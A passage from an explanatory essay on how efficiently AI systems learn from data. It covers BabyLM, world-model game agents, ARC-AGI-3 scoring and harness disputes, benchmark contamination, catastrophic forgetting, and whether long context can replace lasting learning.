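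The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but that efficiency may not depend on a single undiscovered algorithm. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that a brain could plausibly use, but Gwern says that none has clearly beaten backpropagation, the standard method of calculating the gradients used in training. Different network designs also tend to improve at similar rates as they grow. This is evidence against an easy replacement for current methods, although researchers may simply not have found a better one yet.

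The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unequal comparisons. People start with years of experience while networks start from random parameters, children see and touch things while many models only read, and the model in a car is far smaller than a brain. Companies have also had little reason to use less data while more text was easy to get. That is changing. According to Kim and colleagues, web text grows by about 3% a year while computing for pretraining grows fourfold.

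This explanation works best for self-driving cars and for systems like DQN, which started with no prior learning. Narrow tests that try to give models and animals equal experience also lend it some support. One such test compared image models with newborn chicks raised in virtual reality. Gwern reads these tests as evidence that networks can learn from small amounts of data about as well as animals do.

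It works less well for language. The best result with a child's quantity of text cut the data needed by a factor of about 13, and that took a large model and hundreds of passes through the data. The gap between models and people is a factor of 100,000, which leaves a factor of nearly 8,000 for other causes. Some of that reflects the models' broader knowledge, and the essay attributes much of the rest to what children see, hear and touch. But the example of blind people is evidence against the quantity of sensory data as an explanation.

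The essay and Byrnes both say that today's language models lack a good way to learn and plan with a model of the world. The essay predicts that known methods will provide most of what is missing, but will use more computing for each piece of data. Byrnes expects a new method that needs less data and less computing.

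## Experiments in learning from less data

Several research groups have limited machines to roughly the amount of data a person gets, or have tried to make them learn more from a fixed amount. The data savings for text so far are small compared with the 100,000-fold gap between leading models and people. The savings for video games are much larger, though they usually require extra computing.

### Language from 100 million words

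In the BabyLM competition, held every year since 2023, entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller division. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that they based the larger limit on an estimate that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12, which they rounded up.

The main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score about 89%, and their pooled answers score 96%. EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge, also compares probabilities. Other tests check whether a model can track the contents of several boxes, form the past tense of an invented verb such as "veed",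 or predict which words people read more slowly.

A model called GPT-BERT won both divisions of the BabyLM Challenge in 2024. It was trained both to predict the next word, as GPT models are, and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, as the older BERT model was. Its designers shifted the fill-in answers by one position so that a single network could do both. A mix of about one part next-word prediction to seven parts filling in worked well. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, report that the model trained on 100 million words came within 2.5 points of individual people on BLiMP.

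For the 2025 round, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes through their training text and retrained GPT-BERT under the new rule as a baseline. GPT-BERT still led the 100-million-word division, with a combined score of 43.5 against 39.0 for the best new model, according to *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025). New models won the smaller division, with 42.3 against 37.4.

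Two systems from the 2026 round show the current state of such models. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a network that needs only 12 million parameters because it reuses its layers. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) presents models that learn how to split words into pieces during training instead of using a fixed list of tokens. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| System | BLiMP, 10 million words | BLiMP, 100 million words | EWoK, 10 million words | EWoK, 100 million words |
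|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT (2024) | 81.2 | 86.1 | 54.6 | 58.4 |
| Official GPT-2 baseline (2026) | 65.2 | 74.7 | 50.6 | 54.4 |
| Looped GPT-BERT (2026) | 71.2 | – | 49.1 | – |
| SubSegGPT (2026) | 68.8 | 78.2 | 49.8 | 51.7 |
| SubSegDeBERTa (2026) | 64.7 | 78.2 | 51.0 | 55.4 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The lower grammar scores in 2026 don't mean that the methods got worse, because the 2024 winner's designers could choose its training text and train on it as many times as they liked. In both years the models learned a good deal of grammar and almost no everyday knowledge. On the test with boxes, the 2026 baseline scored 19.1% after 10 million words, about the same as guessing among the five possible answers.

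The claim that the first round's winners outperformed Llama 2, a Meta model trained on trillions of words, needs qualifying because the tests focus heavily on grammar, which takes far less text to learn than facts do. Small models also lack some of the abilities that make large ones useful. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing fine-tuning with prompts that contained no worked examples, but concluded that the models had seen too little text for in-context learning to work reliably. They cite an earlier finding that the circuits needed for in-context learning appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

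### What helped and what did not

Hu and colleagues statistically compared the methods used in the 2024 entries. New training objectives raised the average score by about 4.5 points, better training text by 4.8 and new network designs by 3.5. Building in assumptions about language lowered it by 7.3 points. Entries that used more computing also scored higher, which is partly why the organisers later capped the number of passes over the training data. Under the cap, computing and scores were no longer strongly linked in the two text-only divisions.

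The most popular idea was curriculum learning, ordering the text from easy to hard. Entrants ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity. In the 2024 comparison, the method was associated with scores 3.6 points lower, a difference just short of statistical significance. It was not among the best approaches in 2023 or 2025 either.

One version that did work, according to The Transmitter, was a 2024 entry by Suchir Salhan and collaborators, who left the sentences in place and changed which words they hid. The model first practised filling in nouns and verbs, and only later other kinds of word, such as conjunctions and adjectives. This may be closer to a baby's situation, since babies hear adults speak in full sentences but understand only a few of the words. Ordering text by how it affects the model's own predictions has also made a substantial difference,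 though it is doubtful that children learn that way.

Adding images to the training data has not helped so far, even though many researchers expect sight to make words easier to learn. No entry that used images beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025. This is weak evidence against the idea, because few teams tried it and the 2025 organisers suspected that the image data they supplied had hurt entrants' results. Learning from a larger model's feedback also did not beat plain training on text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the separate divisions for images and feedback.

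Speech addressed to children has not clearly helped either. In *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) point to two small models that scored the same on BLiMP, one trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed talk with children and the other on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. But another team got better results from child-oriented text than from Wikipedia.

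Bazin and colleagues also looked at constructions that children rarely hear but still master. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the auxiliary of the main clause, not the earlier "is". On questions of this type, models trained on up to 50 million words scored barely above chance, and more text did not help. By the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words, children handle grammar much as adults do. They also hear each sentence once, whereas a model that makes ten passes through 100 million words processes a billion words.

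The BabyLM results don't settle whether children are born with some knowledge of grammar. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky argue that they must be, because children hear too little language to learn grammar from it. Models without built-in grammar have not reached a child's level on a child's data, so the results don't support some researchers' claim that language models have refuted this argument. The results don't show that Chomsky was right either, because a better general method might reach that level.

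### First words from recordings

Training on text leaves out two problems that a child has to solve: finding words in a stream of sound and linking them to things. Vong and colleagues (2024) studied the second problem using 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours. One network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for the words spoken at that moment. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and words came from the same moment and less alike when they did not.

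The researchers then gave the model a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's recordings. It chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With unfamiliar pictures of objects on a plain background, accuracy fell to about 35%. These results show that a general learning method can pick up the meanings of some common nouns from very little experience. However, the main test covered only 22 categories, and people had already transcribed the speech into words.

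Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), at Uri Hasson's laboratory in Princeton, tackled the other problem with far more data. For *The Richness of Experience*, they recorded 15 families at home for 12 to 14 hours a day during a child's first 1,000 days. They trained a separate model for each of eight children on the speech near that child, in the order it occurred. The first part of each model learned to divide sound into short units. The second part learned to predict the next unit, and the system stored as words the sequences it could reliably predict.

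The models learned about 37 of the 39 English speech sounds, mostly within 12 to 15 months of recorded time. The researchers compared the models' vocabulary growth with parents' monthly reports on a standard list of 649 words. On average, the models reached each stage within 22 days of the child.

Two choices make this match less impressive. The researchers adjusted three settings for each child, including the learning rate, so the models did not predict from the recordings alone which children would learn quickly. They also had to extend the children's curves beyond 16 months, when the reports of comprehension ended. In addition, a child was counted as having learned a word when parents reported that the child understood it, while a model only had to predict the word's sound correctly 15 times. The models received only audio, so they could not link the word "cup" to the object. Their input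 was also cleaner than a child's, because a speech program had read the transcripts aloud without household noise.

The experiment gives better evidence about how much experience is needed. For the child the researchers studied most closely, a model given 10% of each day's speech learned none of the listed words in 24 months. With 30% it learned 80 words, and with 70% it learned about 90% as many as it did with all the speech. The model also needed 25 to 30 rounds of practice a day, mostly repeating earlier speech. At about 10 million words a year, that comes to 250 to 300 million words of annual practice. The researchers compare this to the replay of memories during sleep, but the recordings can't show whether a child's brain repeats speech on a similar scale.

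### Practising in imagination

In games, the most effective way to save data has been to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. DQN also reused its experience, but it could only replay what had actually happened. With a world model, an agent can try actions that it never took:

1. The agent plays for a while, and the program stores each situation, action, result and reward.
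2. Training adjusts the world model to predict the next situation and the reward from the current situation and action.
3. The program picks a stored situation and lets the agent act from there, with the world model supplying the consequences.
4. Training makes actions that led to high predicted rewards more likely.
5. The agent returns to the real game, and its new experience corrects the world model.

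For an imagined sequence of *n* steps, the estimated value is

*R* = *r*<sub>1</sub> + *γr*<sub>2</sub> + … + *γ*<sup>*n*−1</sup>*r*<sub>*n*</sub> + *γ*<sup>*n*</sup>*V*(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here each *r* is a predicted reward, *γ* is the discount for later rewards, and *V*(*s*<sub>*n*</sub>) is a learned estimate of the rewards that will follow the last imagined situation. If the program imagines 100 sequences of 15 steps from one real situation, it gets 1,500 steps of practice without playing the game. But any mistake the world model makes affects every later step of the sequence.

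EfficientZero V2 (2024) uses its world model to look ahead before each move. It samples a few possible actions, simulates their results and spends more of its simulations on the promising ones. It also revisits old experience with its improved model. In the standard Atari 100k test, it played each of 26 games for 100,000 steps. Each step lasts four frames, so it had 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play, per game. This is one five-hundredth of what DQN had.

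Researchers usually report such results on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human baseline. According to the LessWrong essay on which Byrnes commented, EfficientZero V2 had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. It beat the human baseline on only 15 of the 26 games. The mean can still be high because scores above the baseline have no upper limit. A score of 10 on one game adds 0.38 to the mean of 26 games, while scoring 0 instead of 1 on another lowers it by only 0.04.

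The agent does worst at long games where rewards are rare and it has to explore. In *Private Eye*, a detective game, it scored about 100 points against almost 70,000 for the human player. It also scored lower than the human player in *Frostbite*, the igloo-building game that DQN had played badly. A world model can help the agent make better use of a reward it has found, but it doesn't help the agent work out where to look for one. People have some idea of where to look from the start, because they recognise doors, keys and igloos.

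Dreamer 4 (2025) learned to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft*, which takes thousands of actions in the right order, without playing the real game during training. Danijar Hafner and two colleagues trained its world model on about 2,500 hours of recorded play, then let the agent practise inside the model. It was the first system to obtain diamonds from recordings alone, and it did better than an earlier OpenAI system that had used 100 times as much data. However, it succeeded in only 0.7% of its hour-long test games.

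The recordings came from people who knew how to play, so Dreamer 4 avoided much of the exploration that EfficientZero V2 had to do. An earlier version, DreamerV3, had found diamonds without human examples, but by playing the real game. Dreamer 4 also needed few records of the players' controls. When only 100 of the 2,500 hours included keyboard and mouse movements, it still learned most of what it could learn about the effects of actions from full records. This matters for robots and other machines because ordinary video is plentiful but rarely includes a record of anyone's controls.

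### Getting more from the same text

Language models can also benefit from training on artificial data. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) began training models on patterns that contained no language. Each pattern is a 12 × 12 grid of cells that update simultaneously at each step. A small random network sets the rule for how a cell's neighbours affect its next state. Every sequence follows a different rule, so the model has to infer the rule from earlier steps to predict the next token.

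The researchers trained the models on 164 million tokens of these patterns, then on ordinary text. Models that skipped the patterns needed up to 1.6 times as many tokens in total to reach the same loss. The pattern-trained models also had a final perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) about 4 to 6% lower in most tests. Starting with the patterns worked better than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of real text. Gains on reasoning tests were modest. On school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts allowed, the success rate rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

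Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining stays closer to the original text. It finds pairs of documents on similar subjects and trains a model to write one when given the other. That model then writes new documents for the training set. Yang (2026) stresses in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that the method does not copy answers from a stronger chatbot, although it uses a separate model to find the pairs.

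The LessWrong essay reports that this achieved up to 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought. If scores rise by a similar amount with each doubling of data, 60% of the improvement is equivalent to having about six times as much text (20<sup>0.6</sup>), not 12 times.

### What 1,000 worked examples can teach

The largest reduction in data came after pretraining. In 2025 Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 problems with worked solutions. Before this training, the model solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. The resulting model, s1, solved 15, or 17 when software made it keep reasoning when it would otherwise have stopped. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

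The model most likely learned algebra and geometry in pretraining, since a thousand examples are too few to teach them. Alibaba had already trained it on about 18 trillion tokens, and it could solve some of the contest problems before it saw the examples. The examples probably taught it to use what it knew in long, careful solutions. The model solved only 16 contest problems when trained on all 59,000 problems the team had collected, compared with 15 when trained on the thousand, which fits this explanation.

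The figure of 1,000 problems also understates the work involved, because the team selected them from the larger collection for difficulty, variety and quality, and a stronger Google model wrote the solutions. The result does not contradict Patel's point that developers buy large amounts of expert work, because much of that work covers skills that a model has not already partly learned. Yang's thesis makes a similar distinction, describing teaching a pretrained model new knowledge from a small set of documents as still highly data-inefficient.

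### Which savings cost more computing

The cellular automata save both data and computing, because for a model of a given size, reaching the same loss with 1.6 times fewer tokens cuts the computing by about the same factor. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples also saves both, but only for someone who already has an expensively pretrained model.

The other methods that greatly reduce the need for data do so by using more computing. Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining has to find pairs of related documents, train a second model and generate new text. EfficientZero V2 and Dreamer 4 need less real play because they do a lot of simulated play, and the Princeton models needed dozens of rounds of practice for each day of speech. This approach suits developers who are short of data but have enough processors.

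Byrnes objects that such results are weak evidence about how people learn. A person replaying a chess game in their head takes in little else, so mental practice uses time that could have gone to new experience. An agent's imagined games come on top of its two hours of Atari. If they count as practice, much of its advantage over DQN disappears. One reader replied that the brain might run simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, which would make the agent's training more like a person's, but Byrnes does not find this plausible.

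## Learning new tasks after training

A trained model can still learn in context, from instructions, examples or its own trial and error, but the effect normally ends with the session. By late 2026 the best models could learn small, unfamiliar games within a session in fewer moves than most people need. Lasting learning, which would leave the model better at a task a week later without the same material in its prompt, is far less developed. This is partly because changing a network's parameters to add one skill can damage others.

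### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

The best-known tests of learning within a session are the ARC-AGI series, which Chollet began in 2019. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one puzzle, the first grid is 3 × 3 and the second is 9 × 9. The rule is to replace each coloured cell in the first grid with a copy of that whole grid, and each black cell with an empty 3 × 3 block. If only the centre and top left cells of the first grid are coloured, the second grid has a copy of the first in its centre and another in its top left corner.

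Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. The puzzles need no language or facts, only what the designers call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects hold together. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report on the newest test in the series.

Language models that answered straight away did badly on these puzzles, and making them larger helped little. In 2024 two other approaches worked much better. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models reasoned at length before answering. Contest entrants used test-time training, which fine-tunes a temporary copy of a model on the examples in a single puzzle, usually with rotated or recoloured versions of those examples added. This method scored 53.5% on the private puzzles.

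ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. The winner of that year's contest scored 24%. In December 2026, four teams passed 85%, the threshold for a grand prize that nobody had won before. The top entry, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The system used open-source AI and had no internet access, according to a press release from Chen's team, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Progress did not require a large model, since a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard.

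ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player should have learned in earlier ones.

The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and the designers tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games. Dubey and colleagues removed much the same cues from their platform game. The games also pause until the player moves, so thinking slowly doesn't lower a model's score, unlike in the live games where GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell sharply.

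### Scoring by number of moves

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person:

level score = (*h* / *a*)<sup>2</sup>

Here *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of actions the model took. If the baseline is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves doesn't lower the score.

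Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts once, the second twice, and so on up to five times. Suppose a model matches the baseline on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0) / 15 ≈ 32%

Perfect play on the first four levels would have earned it at most 10/15, or 67%. The total score is the average over all games.

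ARC Prize has changed the baseline since the launch, so descriptions of the test conflict. The Decoder reported the original rule, under which *h* came from the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rule depended too much on luck, because an early choice could rule out the shortest route before a player could know it. In April 2026 the organisation switched to the median player on each level. It also raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%, so that a fast level could partly make up for a slow one. Together, the changes raised both human and AI scores by about half a percentage point.

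The rules are still slightly inconsistent about the maximum score for a level. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets it at 1.15, but the formula in the technical report limits the ratio to 1.15 before squaring it, which allows 1.32. No game can score above 100% in either version.

The median covers only the people who finished the level, so it is a higher standard than the median of everyone who tried. ARC Prize tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. In the 25 games it has published, they finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. A game qualified for the test if two people finished it. People can therefore solve 100% of the games as a group, but a typical person would get stuck in many of them.

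A forum user called momom2 complains that the metric hides superhuman performance and penalizes anything below human level so heavily that it is almost pass-or-fail. Squaring does lower scores sharply near the top, so a model that finished every level with 41% more actions than the baseline would score only 50%. But squaring doesn't explain why the first results were so low. The best model at launch scored 0.5%, while a model that finished only the easy opening level at the baseline speed would score about 2 to 5% in games with six to ten levels.

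### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The table shows how quickly scores rose in 2026. The last column gives results with software that kept more of the model's earlier work between moves.

| When | Model | Standard set-up | With more memory between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
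| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is from Faisal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gave 79%.

The early failures often came from not combining observations. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. In one game, Opus 4.7 had worked out by the sixth step that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never inferred that reproducing the target picture required lining up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as *Tetris* and *Frogger*. GPT-5.5 guessed that one game might be *Breakout*,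 treated an object in the middle as the ball, and made no progress. People make this kind of mistake too, like the players who went straight to the princess in Dubey's experiment.

GPT-6 Astra was much better at working out how a game worked. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of the game and planning moves. In effect, it built a world model in text while playing, whereas EfficientZero V2 had to train one into its parameters. Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. On average, it took 51.7% fewer actions per level, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

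At least for small games that wait for each move, this is strong evidence against the prediction by Togelius and colleagues that a language model would almost certainly fail at an unfamiliar game. DQN had almost 500 times as much practice as the human tester, whereas the best models can now learn tasks of this kind within a session with no more experience than people need.

AI systems still start with far more experience than people because of pretraining. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes that experience into account, but the ARC-AGI-3 score is based only on moves. The games make prior experience less important by avoiding familiar content, though habits such as testing one action at a time could still have come from training. The score also doesn't include the amount of computing used. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The human testers received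 about $130 for a 90-minute session in which they could play several games, plus $5 for each game they solved.

### The dispute over harnesses

The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% came from the harness, the software that gives a model observations, keeps its notes or memory, and carries out its actions. Between requests, ARC Prize's standard harness preserves only the notes the model writes. The other harness, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. When the record gets too long, the adapter compacts it by condensing the older parts.

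ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness can contain its designers' solution to particular games, so the score partly measures the designers' skill. For the same reason, ARC Prize ignores all scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

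Even so, a harness can contain a useful general method. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With the harness, Claude models scored about 99% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35%, up from 13.33% without it. But the public games are easier than the private ones, and when a game scored below 80, the team reran it with a different model or setting and kept the better result.

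The argument became public in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI then ran Sol with reasoning retained and compaction switched on, and reported 38.3%. Chollet replied that a harness made for the benchmark was not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer were fair if the organisation reported them and the cost. He accepted that this might give different providers different advantages.

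When Astra came out in September, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, also points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the standard harness with maximum reasoning. A good record of what had already happened apparently helped more than extra reasoning before each move.

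Constantin's title overstates the case, however. The model also made a large difference, since Sol reached 38.3% and Astra 99.9% with similar memory settings. The adapter doesn't contain solutions to the games, and it is probably the fairer choice for comparing models with people, who remember their earlier reasoning without special software. The standard harness is more useful for comparing companies' models with one another, as long as it doesn't suit one company's software better.

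### Training on earlier puzzles

A high score is also less impressive if a model has practised on very similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and the prompt did not include the test's name or the colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning still correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta.

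This shows that the model had been exposed to ARC data, which is unsurprising since the public puzzles have been online since 2019, but not that it had memorised any private puzzle. ARC Prize is concerned about a subtler shortcut. A developer could have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. The private puzzles would then contain little that was new to the model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as a new form of benchmark contamination and argues that the reasoning of leading models depends on how well their training covers a subject.

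The private games in ARC-AGI-3 make the shortcut harder because they use mechanics that the public ones mostly lack. The designers also rejected pairs of games as too alike if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions. But developers had several months between the launch and Astra's release to build imitation games, and it isn't possible to tell from the published scores whether they did.

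Tufa Labs won the contest held alongside the benchmark, scoring 72.56% on games that ARC Prize keeps entirely private. The entries ran offline. Entrants were allowed to build systems specially for this test, so the result shows that narrow preparation can carry over to new games of the same general kind.

### Whether mastering the games amounts to AGI

OpenAI presented Astra as the start of an AGI era. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later say AGI was created around that time, perhaps with that model. ARC Prize disagreed, even though it defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns. According to Live Science, the organisers stressed that their games are closed and deterministic. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and a level ends when the player has won. A new employee gets much less help in working out what the job is and whether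 they are doing it well.

Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* that a low number of moves does not show what idea a model learned, whether it could use the idea elsewhere, or whether it would abandon the idea when the evidence changed. One system may revise the faulty part of a theory after a failed move, while another tries unrelated theories until one works.

Kim and Kim propose deliberately changing the task. A model that understands a puzzle's rule should still solve it when a tester changes only the colours, and should change its answer to match when the tester changes only the rule. Lake and colleagues made a similar point about DQN and red ice floes. Kim and Kim argue for this kind of test but do not establish how Astra would do on it.

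Faisal reports that ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027 and that it will focus on tasks that require new ideas. None of the existing tests measures lasting learning. The notes in the standard harness last for only one game, so a model that has mastered 54 games starts the 55th with nothing saved from them.

### Why new training can erase old skills

For a neural network to retain something new, its parameters normally have to change, and different skills use many of the same parameters. A network that trains only on new material can therefore lose what it learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

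A network with two parameters is enough to show the problem. Suppose it predicts the price of a bag of fruit:

price = *a* × apples + *b* × pears

Both parameters start at zero. The first training example is a bag with one apple and one pear that costs 4. Training raises both parameters equally, until *a* and *b* are both 2 and the prediction is right. The next example is a single apple that costs 3. Training raises *a* to 3 and leaves *b* at 2, because *b* doesn't affect the prediction for a bag without pears. The network now predicts 5 for the first bag, which costs 4.

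The model could fit both examples perfectly, with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1. Training that alternated between the two examples would have found those values. Training on the second example alone changed a parameter that the first also depended on, and the loss did not include the resulting error on the first.

McCloskey and Cohen described the same effect in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then trained it only on adding two. It soon gave wrong answers to the problems it had learned first. A child who moves on to adding two may make some mistakes but does not lose the earlier lesson so quickly.

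Large language models can forget too, even though they have many more parameters to spread their skills across. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then retested it on general questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, and by 71% when they froze the original parameters and trained a small set of additional ones. Their own method cut the loss to 11%. It gives the model a large table of memory parameters, of which each input uses only a few. Training then changes only the entries that the model uses much more for the new facts than for ordinary text.

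Forgetting is therefore not inevitable, and its severity depends on the training. For example, the model that Xi and colleagues trained in two environments in turn forgot very little. The simplest remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones, as DQN did when it drew random frames from its memory. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead adds a penalty to the loss for changing parameters that mattered to earlier tasks. This protects old skills but leaves the model less freedom to learn new ones.

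### Fast and slow learning in the brain

The brain seems to avoid much of this problem by using separate systems for fast and slow learning. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in each half of the brain, can store an experience after it happens once. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, changes more slowly and holds most long-term knowledge. In 1995 McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly argued that the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex, particularly during sleep. The cortex can then learn them gradually, mixed with older memories, much as a network can learn both fruit prices if the examples alternate.

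Part of the evidence comes from Henry Molaison, whose surgeon removed most of the hippocampus from both sides of his brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy. He kept many older memories but could no longer remember new events. He could still improve at a physical skill, such as tracing a star while watching his hand in a mirror, though he never remembered having practised. So people have more than two kinds of memory, and these divide less neatly than the theory alone suggests.

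A language model has rough equivalents of both systems. The text in its current session stores new information immediately, as the hippocampus does, and its parameters hold what it learned slowly in training. But when the session ends, normally nothing replays the useful parts into the parameters.

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (March 2026), Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argue that engineers now decide what data a model trains on, which method it uses and when training stops, whereas an animal does all of this for itself. They propose a system with three parts. System A learns by observing and predicting, as a model does in pretraining. System B learns from the results of its actions, as in reinforcement learning. System M monitors both and selects which kind of learning to use at each moment.

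The parts are meant to help one another. A child who has watched other people open doors has fewer actions to try, and trying them provides information that watching cannot. System M might detect that predictions about an object keep failing and direct the system to investigate it. Another proposal in the paper is to imitate evolution by using a slow outer process to find good starting settings for learning within a single lifetime.

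The paper sets out a research programme and does not report a working system. It identifies a real division of labour and fits Kriuk's idea that an AI is narrow if people have to do its adapting. But System M may be the hardest part, because choosing what is worth learning is difficult even for people. A system that kept updating itself would still need protection against forgetting.

### Long context or lasting change

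Some researchers doubt that models need to update their parameters at all. If a model can learn from anything in its prompt, a developer could keep the whole history of a job there. Dario Amodei made a similar argument when Patel interviewed him in early 2026. He expected broad training and long prompts to provide most of what people want from learning on the job, and he regarded making prompts longer as largely an engineering problem.

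A million tokens can hold a fairly long period of work recorded as text. It is about 750,000 words, which at Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour is 375 hours, or about nine weeks of full-time work. A working year would take roughly 5 million tokens. Images use up the space much faster. At 1,000 tokens each, one screenshot per second would fill a million tokens in about 17 minutes.

Long prompts also require a lot of computation. A standard language model compares each new token with every earlier one, so it does far more computation per word with a year of history in its prompt than when it has just started. Compaction reduces this by discarding details, but that requires predicting which details will matter later.

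Patel takes the other side in his essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He had explained the problem in 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, with an imagined saxophone lesson. A student plays once, makes a mistake and has to leave. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes before trying for the first time. However good the notes are, nobody learns the saxophone this way. Patel argues that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements as they practise. A model may learn a user's preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

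The saxophone example favours his argument because playing depends on physical skill that is hard to put into words. Much office work is easier to write down. A note that a client wants invoices in euros is enough, and chatbots' memory features already save such notes and add them to later prompts. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, Astra's score rose by 37 points without any change to its parameters, which also supports the case for better records, at least over the length of a game.

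But those results come from games designed to take a person no more than about 20 minutes. Even with a complete record, a model has to find the relevant part every time and work out again what follows from it, while a person who has practised a skill for a year often knows what to do without recalling any particular day.

Developers are meanwhile improving the records. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won first place in ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition with a system that keeps a complete history of what the model saw and did. The model searches this history by writing code, so it doesn't have to reread everything. Because its parameters don't change, it doesn't risk forgetting old skills, but it also gets no better at the next game unless someone gives it the record of the last one.

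## How models solve hard reasoning problems

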